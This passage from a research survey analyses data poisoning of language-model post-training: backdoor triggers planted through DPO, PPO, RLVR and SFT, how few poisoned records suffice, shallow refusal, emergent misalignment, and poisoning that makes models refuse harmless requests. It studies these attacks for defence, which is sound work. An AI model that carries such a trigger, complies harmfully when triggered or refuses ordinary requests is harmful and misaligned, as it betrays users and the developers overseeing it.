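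Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose roughly in a straight line with the rate. For Tesla mentions by Llama-3-8B, the fitted line is

log f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the frequency and r is the poisoning rate. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the frequency by about 4.2. They conclude that even a minimal amount of poison can change a model's behaviour substantially, but their formula points the other way. It predicts Tesla in about 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a rate of 1%, and 4.5% at 3%. Small amounts of poison have some effect, with no safe threshold, but most of the damage comes at the top of the range. The line can't hold everywhere, either. At 5%, three of the six fitted lines predict that the name will appear in more than 100% of answers.

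They tried four other losses that train directly on preferences, using Llama-2-7B. Quality dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO and between 23 and 29 with the others, so the weakness isn't specific to DPO's formula.

A backdoor can also spread to triggers that never appeared in the data. In one experiment, every training prompt stated the current year, which was 2022 or 2023 in clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 in poisoned pairs. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness score was about 63 for the clean years and 27 for the poisoned ones. For years absent from training, it was 63 for 2020 and 2021, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. A test with version numbers showed a similar pattern, though truthfulness changed much less in both tests. The models had evidently learned something like "later than 2023" rather than two particular years.

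The models responded to a date in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that they judged whether they were in training. Fu and colleagues therefore go too far in calling this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training and differently once in use. The practical problem is that a developer who found and blocked the exact triggers in the data could still miss others that work.

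### Ranking an answer higher without writing it

DPO can train on a poisoned answer that the policy didn't generate, but this may not make the policy more likely to write it, because the loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. Suppose a policy gives the clean answer to some prompt once in 100,000 attempts and the poisoned answer once in a million. If training makes the clean answer a thousand times rarer and leaves the poisoned answer's probability unchanged, the poisoned answer becomes 100 times as likely as the clean one, but the policy still writes it only once in a million attempts.

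An October 2026 experiment suggests that something like this happens in practice. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained two models with DPO on Anthropic's preference data after poisoning 10% of the pairs. The trigger was the topic of artificial intelligence rather than a specific word. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer included an unprompted negative view of AI, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

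| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as labelled, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| Poisoned training pairs ranked as labelled, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New AI prompts answered negatively, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| New AI prompts answered negatively, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Both models learned nearly all of the poisoned preferences, but usually did not generate the responses those preferences favored. In the same paper, backdoors planted through SFT succeeded at least 82% of the time, although on different tasks. Wu, Hong and colleagues suggest that DPO's relative objective may explain the low success rate under DPO.

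But the comparison changes two things at once. The first test measures how a model ranks given answers to prompts from its training data, while the second looks at what it writes in reply to new prompts. Some of the gap could arise because the models fail to apply what they learned to new prompts. Testing how they ranked pairs of answers to new prompts would have helped separate the effects of the two changes. Each result also comes from a single training run.

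Attacking DPO worked much better in Sanderson and colleagues' experiment, where poisoning 2% of the data was enough for complete success. This is probably because their backdoor relied on something the model could already do. A language model without safety training will often comply with a harmful request, so the attack only had to undo the refusal, whereas criticizing AI unprompted is a new habit that the model has to learn. The user-vote attack in *LLM Hypnosis*, which tried to teach models new falsehoods, was also far weaker under DPO than under KTO.

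### How many records an attack needs in theory

Nika and colleagues reach a conclusion that seems to contradict most of these experiments. Their attacker adds new pairs to force a chosen policy on a log-linear learner. Let D be the distance between the parameters of the chosen policy and those of the reference policy. If there are no honest data and the attacker must hit the target exactly, DPO requires about

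λD²/0.28

added pairs. The constant λ sets the strength of an extra penalty for moving away from the reference parameters. With λ = 1, a distance of 10 takes about 360 pairs and a distance of 20 takes about 1,440.

They also prove that the attacker needs at least κ times as many pairs against DPO as against RLHF, where κ grows with D. DPO therefore becomes more resistant relative to RLHF as the chosen policy gets further from the reference.

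For the guarantee to show that DPO is harder to poison, κ must be greater than 1. Honest data reduce κ, and once their number exceeds the λD²/0.28 above, κ becomes negative and the guarantee is uninformative. With a distance of 20, this would be the case for a dataset the size of Anthropic's 42,500 harmlessness pairs. The ordinary DPO loss doesn't include the λ penalty, so κ is negative whenever there are honest data. Nika and colleagues also assume that training reaches its optimum. Their analysis therefore leaves out the failure to sample rare answers, which protects real policies from a corrupted reward model.

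Kusaka and colleagues study flips instead of added pairs, and put limits on the smallest number that would produce a given reward. Let d be the list of changes an attack makes to the labels, and let Pd be the part of those changes that the reward model's features can register. The minimum number of flips is at least

‖Pd‖² / max|Pd|

where the denominator is the largest single entry in Pd. If the features can register every change, Pd equals d and this is just the number of flips the attacker started with, so there is nothing to save. In simulations with artificial data, savings appeared once records outnumbered features by about five to one, and the real minimum was within a factor of about four of the limit.

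For a fixed set of features, the calculation is the same whether the developer uses RLHF or DPO, because it depends only on the reward that the labels imply. Their theory therefore gives no reason to think that DPO is easier to poison. Their tests on language models used only DPO, so they cannot show whether it is easier to poison than RLHF. The evidence that it is comes from other experiments.

### Rewards from answer keys

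Many developers now train models for mathematics and programming without preference labels. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program compares the model's final answer with an answer key, or runs its code against a set of tests. The usual algorithm is GRPO, in which each sampled answer to a prompt gets an advantage of

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of answer i. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. Sanderson and colleagues left GRPO out of their experiments because they consider it robust to the poisoning of preference data.

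Preference poisoning can't affect GRPO when the reward uses no preference labels, but that protection comes from the source of the reward, not from GRPO. Developers can also run GRPO on scores from a reward model or an AI judge, as Kim and Choi did, and then corrupted judgements matter again. Answer keys are also annotations, and people make mistakes in them.

Several earlier papers found that wrong answer keys did surprisingly little harm. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, traced part of this result to correct keys that had been mislabelled as wrong. They rechecked a set of maths problems whose keys were all supposed to be wrong and found that about 16% were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in others the checking program had failed to recognise a correct answer written in a different format.

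After removing these, they trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model on keys that really were all wrong. Its accuracy was 8.5% to 10% lower than with clean keys, about the same as when they rewarded the model only for formatting its answer correctly. With 10% of the keys wrong, accuracy was only 1.5% lower. With half of the keys wrong, five modified training methods, some meant to cope with noise, did no better than ordinary GRPO.

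The wrong keys in this experiment were answers that the model itself had produced, so it could easily match them and earn rewards for its own mistakes. Random numbers used as keys did more damage and left the model worse than before training. The formula for the advantage plausibly explains why. If none of 16 answers matches the key, all the advantages are zero and the prompt has no effect. If one matches by luck, its advantage is about 3.9, so training strongly reinforces an arbitrary guess.

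Errors by real annotators can be worse than these tests suggest. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries, and corrected 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. All of this evidence concerns accidental errors and lost ability, not attacks on safety.

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in RLVR*, did attack safety. They added about 200 poisoned prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems, roughly 2% of the total, without changing the checking program. After GRPO training, five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters produced harmful answers to 60% to 76% of triggered prompts. Models trained on clean data did so for 11% to 26% of the same prompts. The two groups were about equally safe without the trigger and about equally good at the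 tasks they had trained on.

The attack works because the program checks only the final answer. If a correct answer comes with harmful text, the reward reinforces both. A developer who read the poisoned prompts would probably notice them, since they put harmful requests among ordinary maths, science or programming problems. But the result shows that rule-based rewards don't always protect against poisoned data.

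### Rewards from rubrics

For tasks without a single right answer, some developers use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge checks one by one. In the version *CARE* (2026) describes, each prompt has its own rubric, and the reward is the share of its criteria that the answer meets. The rubric replaces the reward model, and a policy can exploit its faults in the same way. A criterion may contain a loophole, or the rubric may miss some kinds of bad answer.

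GRPO can greatly amplify the effect of one bad criterion out of ten, even though that criterion can change the reward by only 0.1. If all the sampled answers do equally well on the other nine criteria, the whole difference in reward comes from the bad one, and dividing by the standard deviation makes that small difference count as much as a large one. The damage should be greatest late in training, when most answers already meet the sound criteria.

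*RubricArmor* (2026) presents a system that looks for such faults automatically. One part searches for answers that satisfy a rubric but fail to do the task properly, and another rewrites the rubric until those answers score lower. Both papers deal with accidental flaws, but a rubric writer could introduce the same flaws on purpose. A corrupted criterion would affect every answer the policy writes to that prompt during training, whereas a flipped preference label directly affects only the two answers it compares.

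## What do corrupted safety examples do in supervised fine-tuning, and how many does it take?

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model directly on the example answer, without a reward or comparison in between. A corrupted record that pairs a harmful request with a helpful reply therefore trains the model to write that reply, even if it would never have done so on its own. Refusal is also easy to undo, because much of it depends on the first few words of the answer.

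### Why refusal is easy to displace

A language model writes one token at a time, and the SFT loss has a separate term for each token:

L(π) = −E[Σ log π(y_t | x, y_<t)]

Here y_t is the token at position t, y_<t is the part of the answer before it, and the sum runs over all positions. A 100-token refusal therefore adds 100 terms to the sum, but the model learns much more from some terms than from others.

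Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its answers to 96.1% of 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base version of the model, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When they started its answers with a five-word refusal opening, the longest they tried, the figure fell to 2.1%. For the base version of Gemma 7B, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. A base model can evidently finish a refusal already, so safety training can succeed on ordinary tests by teaching it to start one.

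Safety-trained models are vulnerable when an answer doesn't open with a refusal. Qi and colleagues gave such models the beginning of a harmful answer, and the chance that the models would continue harmfully rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied text got longer. They call this shallow safety alignment and think it arises partly because annotators don't naturally write examples in which the model starts to help and then refuses. Reinforcement learning doesn't solve the problem, since a model that always opens with a refusal is hardly ever penalised for what it would have written after a different opening.

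The loss also favours the first tokens. A training step raises the logit of the correct token in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives it. If the model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 5% and a later word 95%, the step raises the first word's logit 19 times as much.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, turn this into a theorem that covers both SFT and DPO. If the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of its predictions at those positions is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a constant. The theorem probably identifies a real cause but can't show how strong it is. In their measurements, two Llama models gave later tokens a probability of only around 0.5, and at ε = 0.5 the bound is too loose to rule anything out.

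*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen et al., 2025) offers a different explanation. Early tokens affect the prediction of every later token, so the parameters behind them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, while later tokens receive a weaker signal. In Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and base models fell from about 1.8 at the start of an answer to about 0.5 further on. When Bach and colleagues steered the model away from the base model's preferences at every token, the share of harmful openings that led to harmful answers fell from 47.5% to 0.2%. This suggests that weak learning at later positions is a large part of the problem.

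Researchers still treat shallow alignment as a current problem, as *ShallowDefend* did in October 2026. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions that the evidence comes from selected models and settings, and doesn't show that post-training changes only a model's style. Safety training also has some effect beyond the opening of an answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured how much training lowered the log-probability of each token in unsafe answers. At positions 20 to 100, the baseline method lowered it by 3.3 on average, which makes a typical token about 27 times less likely. Training in stages lowered it by 9.0, or a factor of about 8,100.

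A safety-trained model gives the opening of a helpful reply to a harmful request a very low probability, so training on a record that contains such an opening produces almost the largest possible gradient on those first tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. The model's predictions changed most at the first few tokens, and the share of test requests that got a harmful answer rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

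### Too little refusal, or too much

Every training record in that experiment was harmful. *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) instead used datasets of 5,000 records, of which 25 to 100 (0.5% to 2%) were helpful answers to harmful requests and the rest were passages from books. After five passes through the data, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had become moderately harmful. OpenAI's checks disabled the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, presumably because those models had also become moderately harmful.

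The book passages contained no refusals, so nothing in the data taught the models to limit their new behaviour to certain prompts. To plant a backdoor, an attacker also needs examples of the model refusing when the trigger is absent. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) paired each harmful request that had a trigger and a helpful answer with one that had no trigger and a refusal. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 records, 100 of them poisoned. One such model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused every harmful request without it. It also refused 93% of requests with a similar but incorrect trigger. A developer's own safety data would normally supply these refusals, so the attacker may not need to add any.

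Bad labels can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, fine-tuned two OpenAI models on safe questions paired with refusals. They see this as a way to deny people use of a service.

| Model | Safe requests refused after 10 poisoned records | Safe requests with a trigger refused after 20 records |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 57.4% | 77.8% |
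| GPT-4o | 2.3% | 12.5% |

The training sets apparently contained no other data, so the experiment shows how quickly GPT-3.5 can learn to refuse almost anything, not how many bad records a normal dataset could contain before the model was affected. Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o resisted because it reasons better. That is doubtful, since GPT-4o doesn't work through a chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI may have fine-tuned the two models differently.

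In the paper, adding about 30 characters to prompts made Llama Guard 3, a model that screens conversations for unsafe content, block over 97% of requests. This attack left the training data unchanged. Tong and colleagues, however, poisoned a screening model's training data and taught it to pass toxic prompts. The same method should also work to make such a model block safe prompts, because its training labels mark each text as safe or unsafe.

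Developers may find it hard to tell over-refusal caused by poisoning from the ordinary side effects of fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues tested their models on about 100 harmless questions that sound harmful. The original Llama model refused 6% of them, a model fine-tuned on clean data refused 29%, and a poisoned model refused 39%. With so few questions, the difference between the two fine-tuned models could easily be due to chance.

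### Harmless records that do harm

Someone who reads the records one by one can catch an answer that helps with a harmful request or refuses a harmless one. But some records make the model less likely to refuse harmful requests even though both the question and the answer are harmless.

In *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) removed entries with harmful content from two public instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, then searched the remaining records for outliers relative to Llama-2-7B-Chat. They fine-tuned the model on the 100 most extreme outliers and had GPT-4 rate its answers to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5.

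| Fine-tuning data | Harmfulness, Alpaca | Harmfulness, Dolly |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random records | 1.13 | 1.21 |
| The whole dataset | 1.38 | 1.61 |
| 100 unusual records | 3.47 | 3.71 |

The original model scored 1.18, and a model trained on openly harmful records scored 3.55. The unusual but harmless records therefore did about as much damage as harmful ones.

Shallow alignment explains part of this result. In the first version of Guan and colleagues' search, over 90% of the selected records had very short answers. When an answer is only a few tokens long, all of the training applies to the opening tokens, which determine whether the model refuses. But models trained on these records also gave very short answers, which limited how much harm they could do. Guan and colleagues then changed the search to favour longer answers, and the selected records did even more damage, so short answers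 can't be the only cause. They think unusual records push the model's parameters out of the region that safety training had established, though this describes the problem more than it explains it.

The attack records chosen with Llama-2-7B-Chat also weakened the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and four models from other families or generations.

Developers would not normally fine-tune a model on just 100 unusual records, so Guan and colleagues also tested a more realistic dataset of 2,000 records, in which 1% were unusual and the rest were ordinary Dolly records. Those 20 unusual records were enough to make the model more harmful than one trained on randomly chosen records, and the effect was larger with small training batches. Two widely used moderation tools flagged far fewer of the unusual records than of a standard harmful dataset, as expected, since the unusual records contained no harmful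 content.

Checking every label for harm therefore isn't enough to protect a model's refusals, because none of these labels is wrong. The danger depends on how a record interacts with a particular model, which a reviewer can't judge from the text alone. This could also happen by accident, though randomly selected records did little damage here, and an attacker would need a model to search for the damaging ones.

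### Narrow errors and broad misbehaviour

Bad examples can also change behaviour that has nothing to do with their subject. In early 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The users hadn't asked for insecure code, and the answers didn't warn them about it. In conversations unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model sometimes praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

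Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. They created 6,000 questions in each of eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, and used a language model to write correct and incorrect answers. Training GPT-4o on incorrect answers in any of the subjects, but not on correct ones, made it broadly misaligned. Subtly wrong answers did slightly more damage than absurd ones, and they are also harder for a reviewer to spot.

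Emergent misalignment involves more than a loss of refusal. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests, and the bad advice made it about as misaligned as the normal version. They also produced the effect with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded OpenAI's o3-mini for inaccurate answers. The grader gave the model only scores, not examples of malicious behaviour, so the model must already have had some tendency towards it.

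They looked for that tendency with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona", was more active in all the misaligned models they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. On this account, training on bad advice teaches the model to act like the kind of character who would give it.

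The amount of bad data needed depends heavily on the experiment. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) also trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 records, with between 10% and 90% of the records in each set correct. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations.

| Experiment | Bad data | When broad misbehaviour appeared |
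|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Health advice | From 25% bad |
| Wang and colleagues | Insecure code | From 75% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Finance, health and legal advice | Above 75% bad |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Code | Not at any share tested |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code, ordinary test questions | Rare even at 90% bad |
| Dubiński and colleagues | Insecure code, questions with a code-like format | Already present at 5% bad |

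The two thresholds for health advice differ by a factor of three. The bad answers came from different sources and the tests were different, and either difference could explain the gap. The figures from Ouyang and colleagues also need some caution, because their paper describes the effect of 10–25% bad data as insignificant in one place and as a tenfold rise in dangerous answers in another. The thresholds in the table come from their plotted results, which fit the milder description. Two of the three authors also work for Invisible Technologies, which supplies training data and so has an interest in the subject.

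Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that no single threshold exists. On ordinary test questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time and GPT-4.1 at most 2.1%, even when insecure code made up as much as 90% of the training mixture. But when an instruction asked for the answer in a format that resembled the training data, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% with only 20% insecure code. The ordinary data in the mixture had confined the bad behaviour to such contexts instead of preventing it.

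That context can be an ordinary subject, such as fish. In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions. After the researchers reworded three of the questions to mention fishing, seafood or the sea, it gave misaligned answers 1.4% to 8.7% of the time. This is a backdoor with a trigger that nobody chose. A group of bad labels on a single subject could create one by accident.

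Even within one dataset, bad examples differ in their effects. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) reports that removing 20% of the bad examples could lower a model's rate of misaligned answers by 5 percentage points or raise it by 10, depending on which examples were removed. A threshold stated as a percentage therefore applies only to the particular set of examples it was measured on.

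Careless annotators probably won't cause emergent misalignment by themselves. Most of these experiments used deliberately wrong answers written by a language model. When Wang and colleagues trained on bad data written by people, they saw broad misalignment only if the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The experiments also involved many times more bad records than a backdoor with a chosen trigger needs, since a quarter of 6,000 records is 1,500.

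### Does the share matter, or the number?

An attack that needs a fixed share of the data gets harder as datasets grow, while one that needs a fixed number of records does not. Most poisoning experiments can't distinguish the two because they change the number of bad records while keeping the dataset the same size. In Bowen and colleagues' work, for example, a 2% poisoning rate always means 100 records.

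Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for a single pass on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 clean records, with different numbers of poisoned records mixed in at random. The attack success rate depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned records. With that number held fixed, a model trained on 100 times as much clean data was about as easy to backdoor.

They found the same with GPT-3.5 Turbo, for both the harmful-request backdoor and a harmless one that made the model answer in German. The German backdoor needed 50 to 90 poisoned records to get above 80% success, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 records in total. Ninety records are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

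They also fitted a formula to the German results, with n for the size of the dataset and k for the number of poisoned records:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^k)

According to this formula, an attack needs about 32 poisoned records to reach 80% success when n is 1,000, and about 37 when n is 100,000. Souly and colleagues report 50 to 90 from the actual runs, so the formula is a poor guide to how many records an attack needs. It is more useful for showing how little dataset size matters.

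A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose each update averages the gradients of B records and multiplies the result by a learning rate η. A poisoned record with gradient g then moves the model's parameters by ηg/B. If k poisoned records have similar gradients, one pass through the data moves the parameters by about

k · ηg/B

in the attacker's direction. The number of clean records doesn't appear. More clean data means more updates, but it doesn't make any poisoned record's update smaller. Clean records weaken the attack only if their own updates push the other way, and an ordinary question about history or cooking does little to oppose a backdoor for harmful requests.

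The calculation also implies that the learning rate should have a large effect, and Souly and colleagues found that it did. With GPT-3.5 Turbo and datasets of 1,000 records, they needed 90 poisoned records for 80% success at the lowest learning rate they tried, and 20 at a rate 16 times higher. Increasing the amount of data a hundredfold changed the number needed by less. The formula also includes the batch size B, which may be why Guan and colleagues' unusual records did more harm in small batches.

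The order of the records also matters. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned records at the end of training, the attack worked with 100 of them but not with 20. If the learning rate also shrank towards zero during training, as it often does in practice, these records had little effect.

In Rando and Tramèr's PPO experiments, by contrast, the poisoning rate seems to have mattered more than the number of poisoned prompts. Rando is an author of both papers, but the two results come from very different conditions.

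| | Souly and colleagues | Rando and Tramèr |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | SFT | Reward model, then PPO |
| What the poison supplies | The answer to imitate | A label on a pair of answers |
| Size of the clean dataset | Varied a hundredfold | Fixed |
| Meaning of "number" | Poisoned records in the data | Poisoned prompts the policy trained on |
| Clean safety examples | One refusal for each poisoned record | Nearly all of the remaining data |

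The two results conflict much less once we account for what each one counted. Rando and Tramèr counted the poisoned prompts used in PPO, not the corrupted labels used to train the reward model. The reward model's dataset was always the same size, so a higher poisoning rate also meant more corrupted labels. Their experiment therefore doesn't show what effect the same number of corrupted labels would have in a larger dataset.

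Clean safety examples oppose a jailbreak backdoor much more directly than harmless questions do, although they don't contain the trigger. Souly and colleagues always used equal numbers of clean refusals and poisoned records, so their largest datasets had far more harmless questions than their smallest ones but no more refusals for a given amount of poison. Rando and Tramèr's data came from a harmlessness dataset, so most of the clean records taught the model to prefer the safer reply to a harmful request.

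Both results fit the vote-counting account of reward models, in which only honest labels on the same subject outvote corrupted ones. The most useful measure is therefore probably the ratio of corrupted records to clean records that contradict them, regardless of dataset size. This is still a guess for SFT, because Souly and colleagues did not test adding, say, 50 clean refusals for each poisoned record. Such a test would do more to settle the dispute than adding more harmless data again.

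The evidence suggests that in SFT with randomly ordered data, the number of corrupted examples matters more than their share of the dataset. Hillel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about user votes, but they trained with KTO. The question is still open for reward models and PPO.

### Are larger models easier to poison?

Souly and colleagues trained models with 0.6 to 13 billion parameters from scratch. During pretraining, the first stage of training, they inserted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger. At every model size, 250 documents were enough and 100 were not. The largest model trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. By contrast, an attack that needed a fixed share of the data would become less practical as models grow, because larger models usually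 train on more data.

To compare models of different sizes, Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on the same data. They used three kinds of poison: the harmful answers described above, hostile answers to questions about Joe Biden, and a backdoor that made a model write insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2025.

Larger models generally learned the harmful answers and the political bias faster. The harmfulness score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose by 0.063 for each unit increase in the logarithm of model size. If that is the natural logarithm, a model ten times as large would score about 0.15 higher. The code backdoor showed a trend in the same direction, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.13).

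Gemma 2 was an exception because its larger versions learned less from the poison. Bowen and colleagues note that its smallest version was unusually vulnerable, so the larger ones may not be especially robust. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three kinds of poison by the end of training. But an analysis that drops a series after seeing its results is weak evidence, and Rando and Tramèr's two model sizes became vulnerable at about the same poisoning rate. It is safer to conclude that larger size doesn't protect a model than that it always makes poisoning easier.

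Whether an attack needs a fixed share of the data or a fixed number of records is disputed, and the answer greatly affects how many people it would take. An attack that needs 5% of the data would take two full-time saboteurs on a team the size of InstructGPT's, and hundreds on the largest projects. An equal share of InstructGPT's SFT prompts was about 325 per annotator, so if 100 poisoned records are enough, one annotator could have written them all in less than a third of that share. Even on a much larger project, a handful of people might be able to write 100 records.

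## Does later training remove the corruption?

Poisoning the SFT data may not be enough to corrupt the final model, because developers usually follow SFT with DPO or reinforcement learning, and anyone who downloads the model may fine-tune it again. If this later training uses clean data, the corrupted behaviour often stops appearing in tests.

If the attack success rate is zero after later training, the training may have erased the behaviour, or it may only have suppressed it, so that the model could easily regain it. To tell which, a researcher could train the cleaned model and a model that was never poisoned on the same small set of poisoned examples, and see whether the cleaned one picks up the behaviour sooner.

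### What clean training can undo

Sanderson and colleagues planted a jailbreak backdoor in Llama-3 8B and in Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B. The trigger was an ordinary sentence added to a harmful request. Corrupting 2% of the refusal examples, or 90 records, gave an attack success rate above 90% after SFT. They then trained the models on Anthropic's harmlessness pairs with clean labels, and the attack success rate fell to nearly zero at every model size with both DPO and PPO.

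The clean pairs can oppose the backdoor even though they don't contain the trigger. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, analyse what one step of clean training does to a backdoor. To a first approximation,

L_b(after) ≈ L_b(before) − η · (g_b · g_c)

Here L_b is the loss on the backdoor examples, which is low when the backdoor is strong, η is the learning rate, and g_b and g_c are the gradients from the backdoor and clean examples. If the gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and clean training strengthens the backdoor. If they are unrelated, the dot product is close to zero and clean training has little effect on the backdoor. If they point in opposite directions, clean training weakens it.

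Refusals in the later training data should counteract a jailbreak backdoor far more than unrelated records do, as with clean records mixed into the SFT data. Later training should therefore remove the behaviours that its data contradict, and may leave others in place.

### Poison at two stages

The backdoor survives much better if the attacker also corrupts the preference data. Sanderson and colleagues added the same trigger to some preference prompts and flipped their labels. The table shows the results for SFT followed by DPO on the smallest model. The record counts assume the team used all of the roughly 42,500 pairs in Anthropic's harmlessness data.

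| Refusals corrupted in SFT | Pairs corrupted in DPO | Corrupted records (approx.) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | Up to 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Adding percentages across the stages doesn't give a meaningful total, because 1% of the refusals is 45 records and 1% of the pairs is about 425. Sanderson and colleagues do this when they treat 1.5% as a fixed budget and conclude that splitting it between the stages works better than using it all in one. The last row has a higher combined percentage than the row above it (2.5% against 1.5%) but involves fewer records.

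The split attack looks even more efficient when measured by the number of corrupted records. With about 23 corrupted refusals, corrupting 1% of the pairs was enough for complete success. Without those refusals, corrupting 1.5% of the pairs gave 92.8% success, so about 23 records replaced more than 200 corrupted pairs. The exact reduction is unreliable, though, because the gap between 92.8% and 100% is only 18 of the 250 test prompts.

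The paper calls this collaboration "additive", meaning that poison at each stage strengthens the attack. The success rates don't simply sum, since corrupted refusals followed by clean DPO gave 0%. It makes more sense to add the contributions on the log-odds scale. Suppose the log-odds of complying with a triggered request are −8 without poison, and that SFT poison adds 3 and DPO poison adds 7. The model then complies 0.7% of the time with SFT poison alone, 27% with DPO poison alone and 88% with both. These numbers are invented, but they show how poison with almost no visible effect alone can matter a great deal in combination.

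Sanderson and colleagues call the two kinds of poison "complementary" because, with PPO, neither worked without the other. On Llama-3 8B, corrupting 5% of the preference pairs clearly made triggered answers more harmful, but only when the attacker had also corrupted 0.5% of the refusals. The smallest Qwen model resisted the attack even when 2% of the refusals and 10% of the pairs were corrupt. They suggest that a model needs a certain capacity to keep the backdoor through PPO, although only one of their four models fell below that threshold.

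Poisoning PPO probably works only when the SFT data is poisoned too because PPO, unlike DPO, relies on the model to write the harmful answers, and a model that has just learned to refuse almost never writes them. Best-of-N attacks similarly depended on what the model already wrote after SFT.

All these combinations used the same trigger at both stages. Sanderson and colleagues also tried different triggers in Llama-3 8B, as if two attackers were working independently. After SFT and DPO with 1% of the data poisoned at each stage, a clean reward model scored answers without a trigger at 1.14 on average. The DPO trigger lowered this to −5.23, but the SFT trigger lowered it only to 0.44. In the PPO version, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none. Two attackers who haven't agreed on a trigger therefore gain little from each other. The more serious threat is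 one person, or an organised group, with access to both datasets.

### Silenced or erased?

Sanderson and colleagues conclude that clean preference training deactivates an SFT backdoor without eliminating it. Their main evidence is that the backdoor reappears when the preference data are poisoned too. But in those runs, the poisoned SFT model undergoes poisoned DPO or PPO with no clean stage in between. The runs show that poisoned preference data can build on the earlier poisoning, but they don't test whether any of the backdoor remains after clean training.

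One experiment put Llama-3 8B through poisoned SFT, then clean DPO, then PPO with 5% of the pairs corrupted. The clean DPO stage largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned PPO stage did not restore it. Results for Qwen3 8B were similar. When the attacker poisoned the DPO stage instead of SFT, the backdoor lasted into PPO.

PPO's failure to revive the backdoor is weak evidence that clean DPO erased it, because PPO can only reinforce answers that the policy writes. If 5% of 42,500 prompts contain the trigger, one pass includes about 2,100 of them. A model that complies with 90% of those prompts gives the corrupted reward model about 1,900 harmful answers to reward. If clean DPO has cut compliance to 0.1%, the model gives it about two. PPO would then fail to revive the backdoor even if clean DPO had only suppressed it, so whether this backdoor was erased remains an open question. Retraining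 with a few poisoned SFT records would be a better test, because those records supply the harmful answers.

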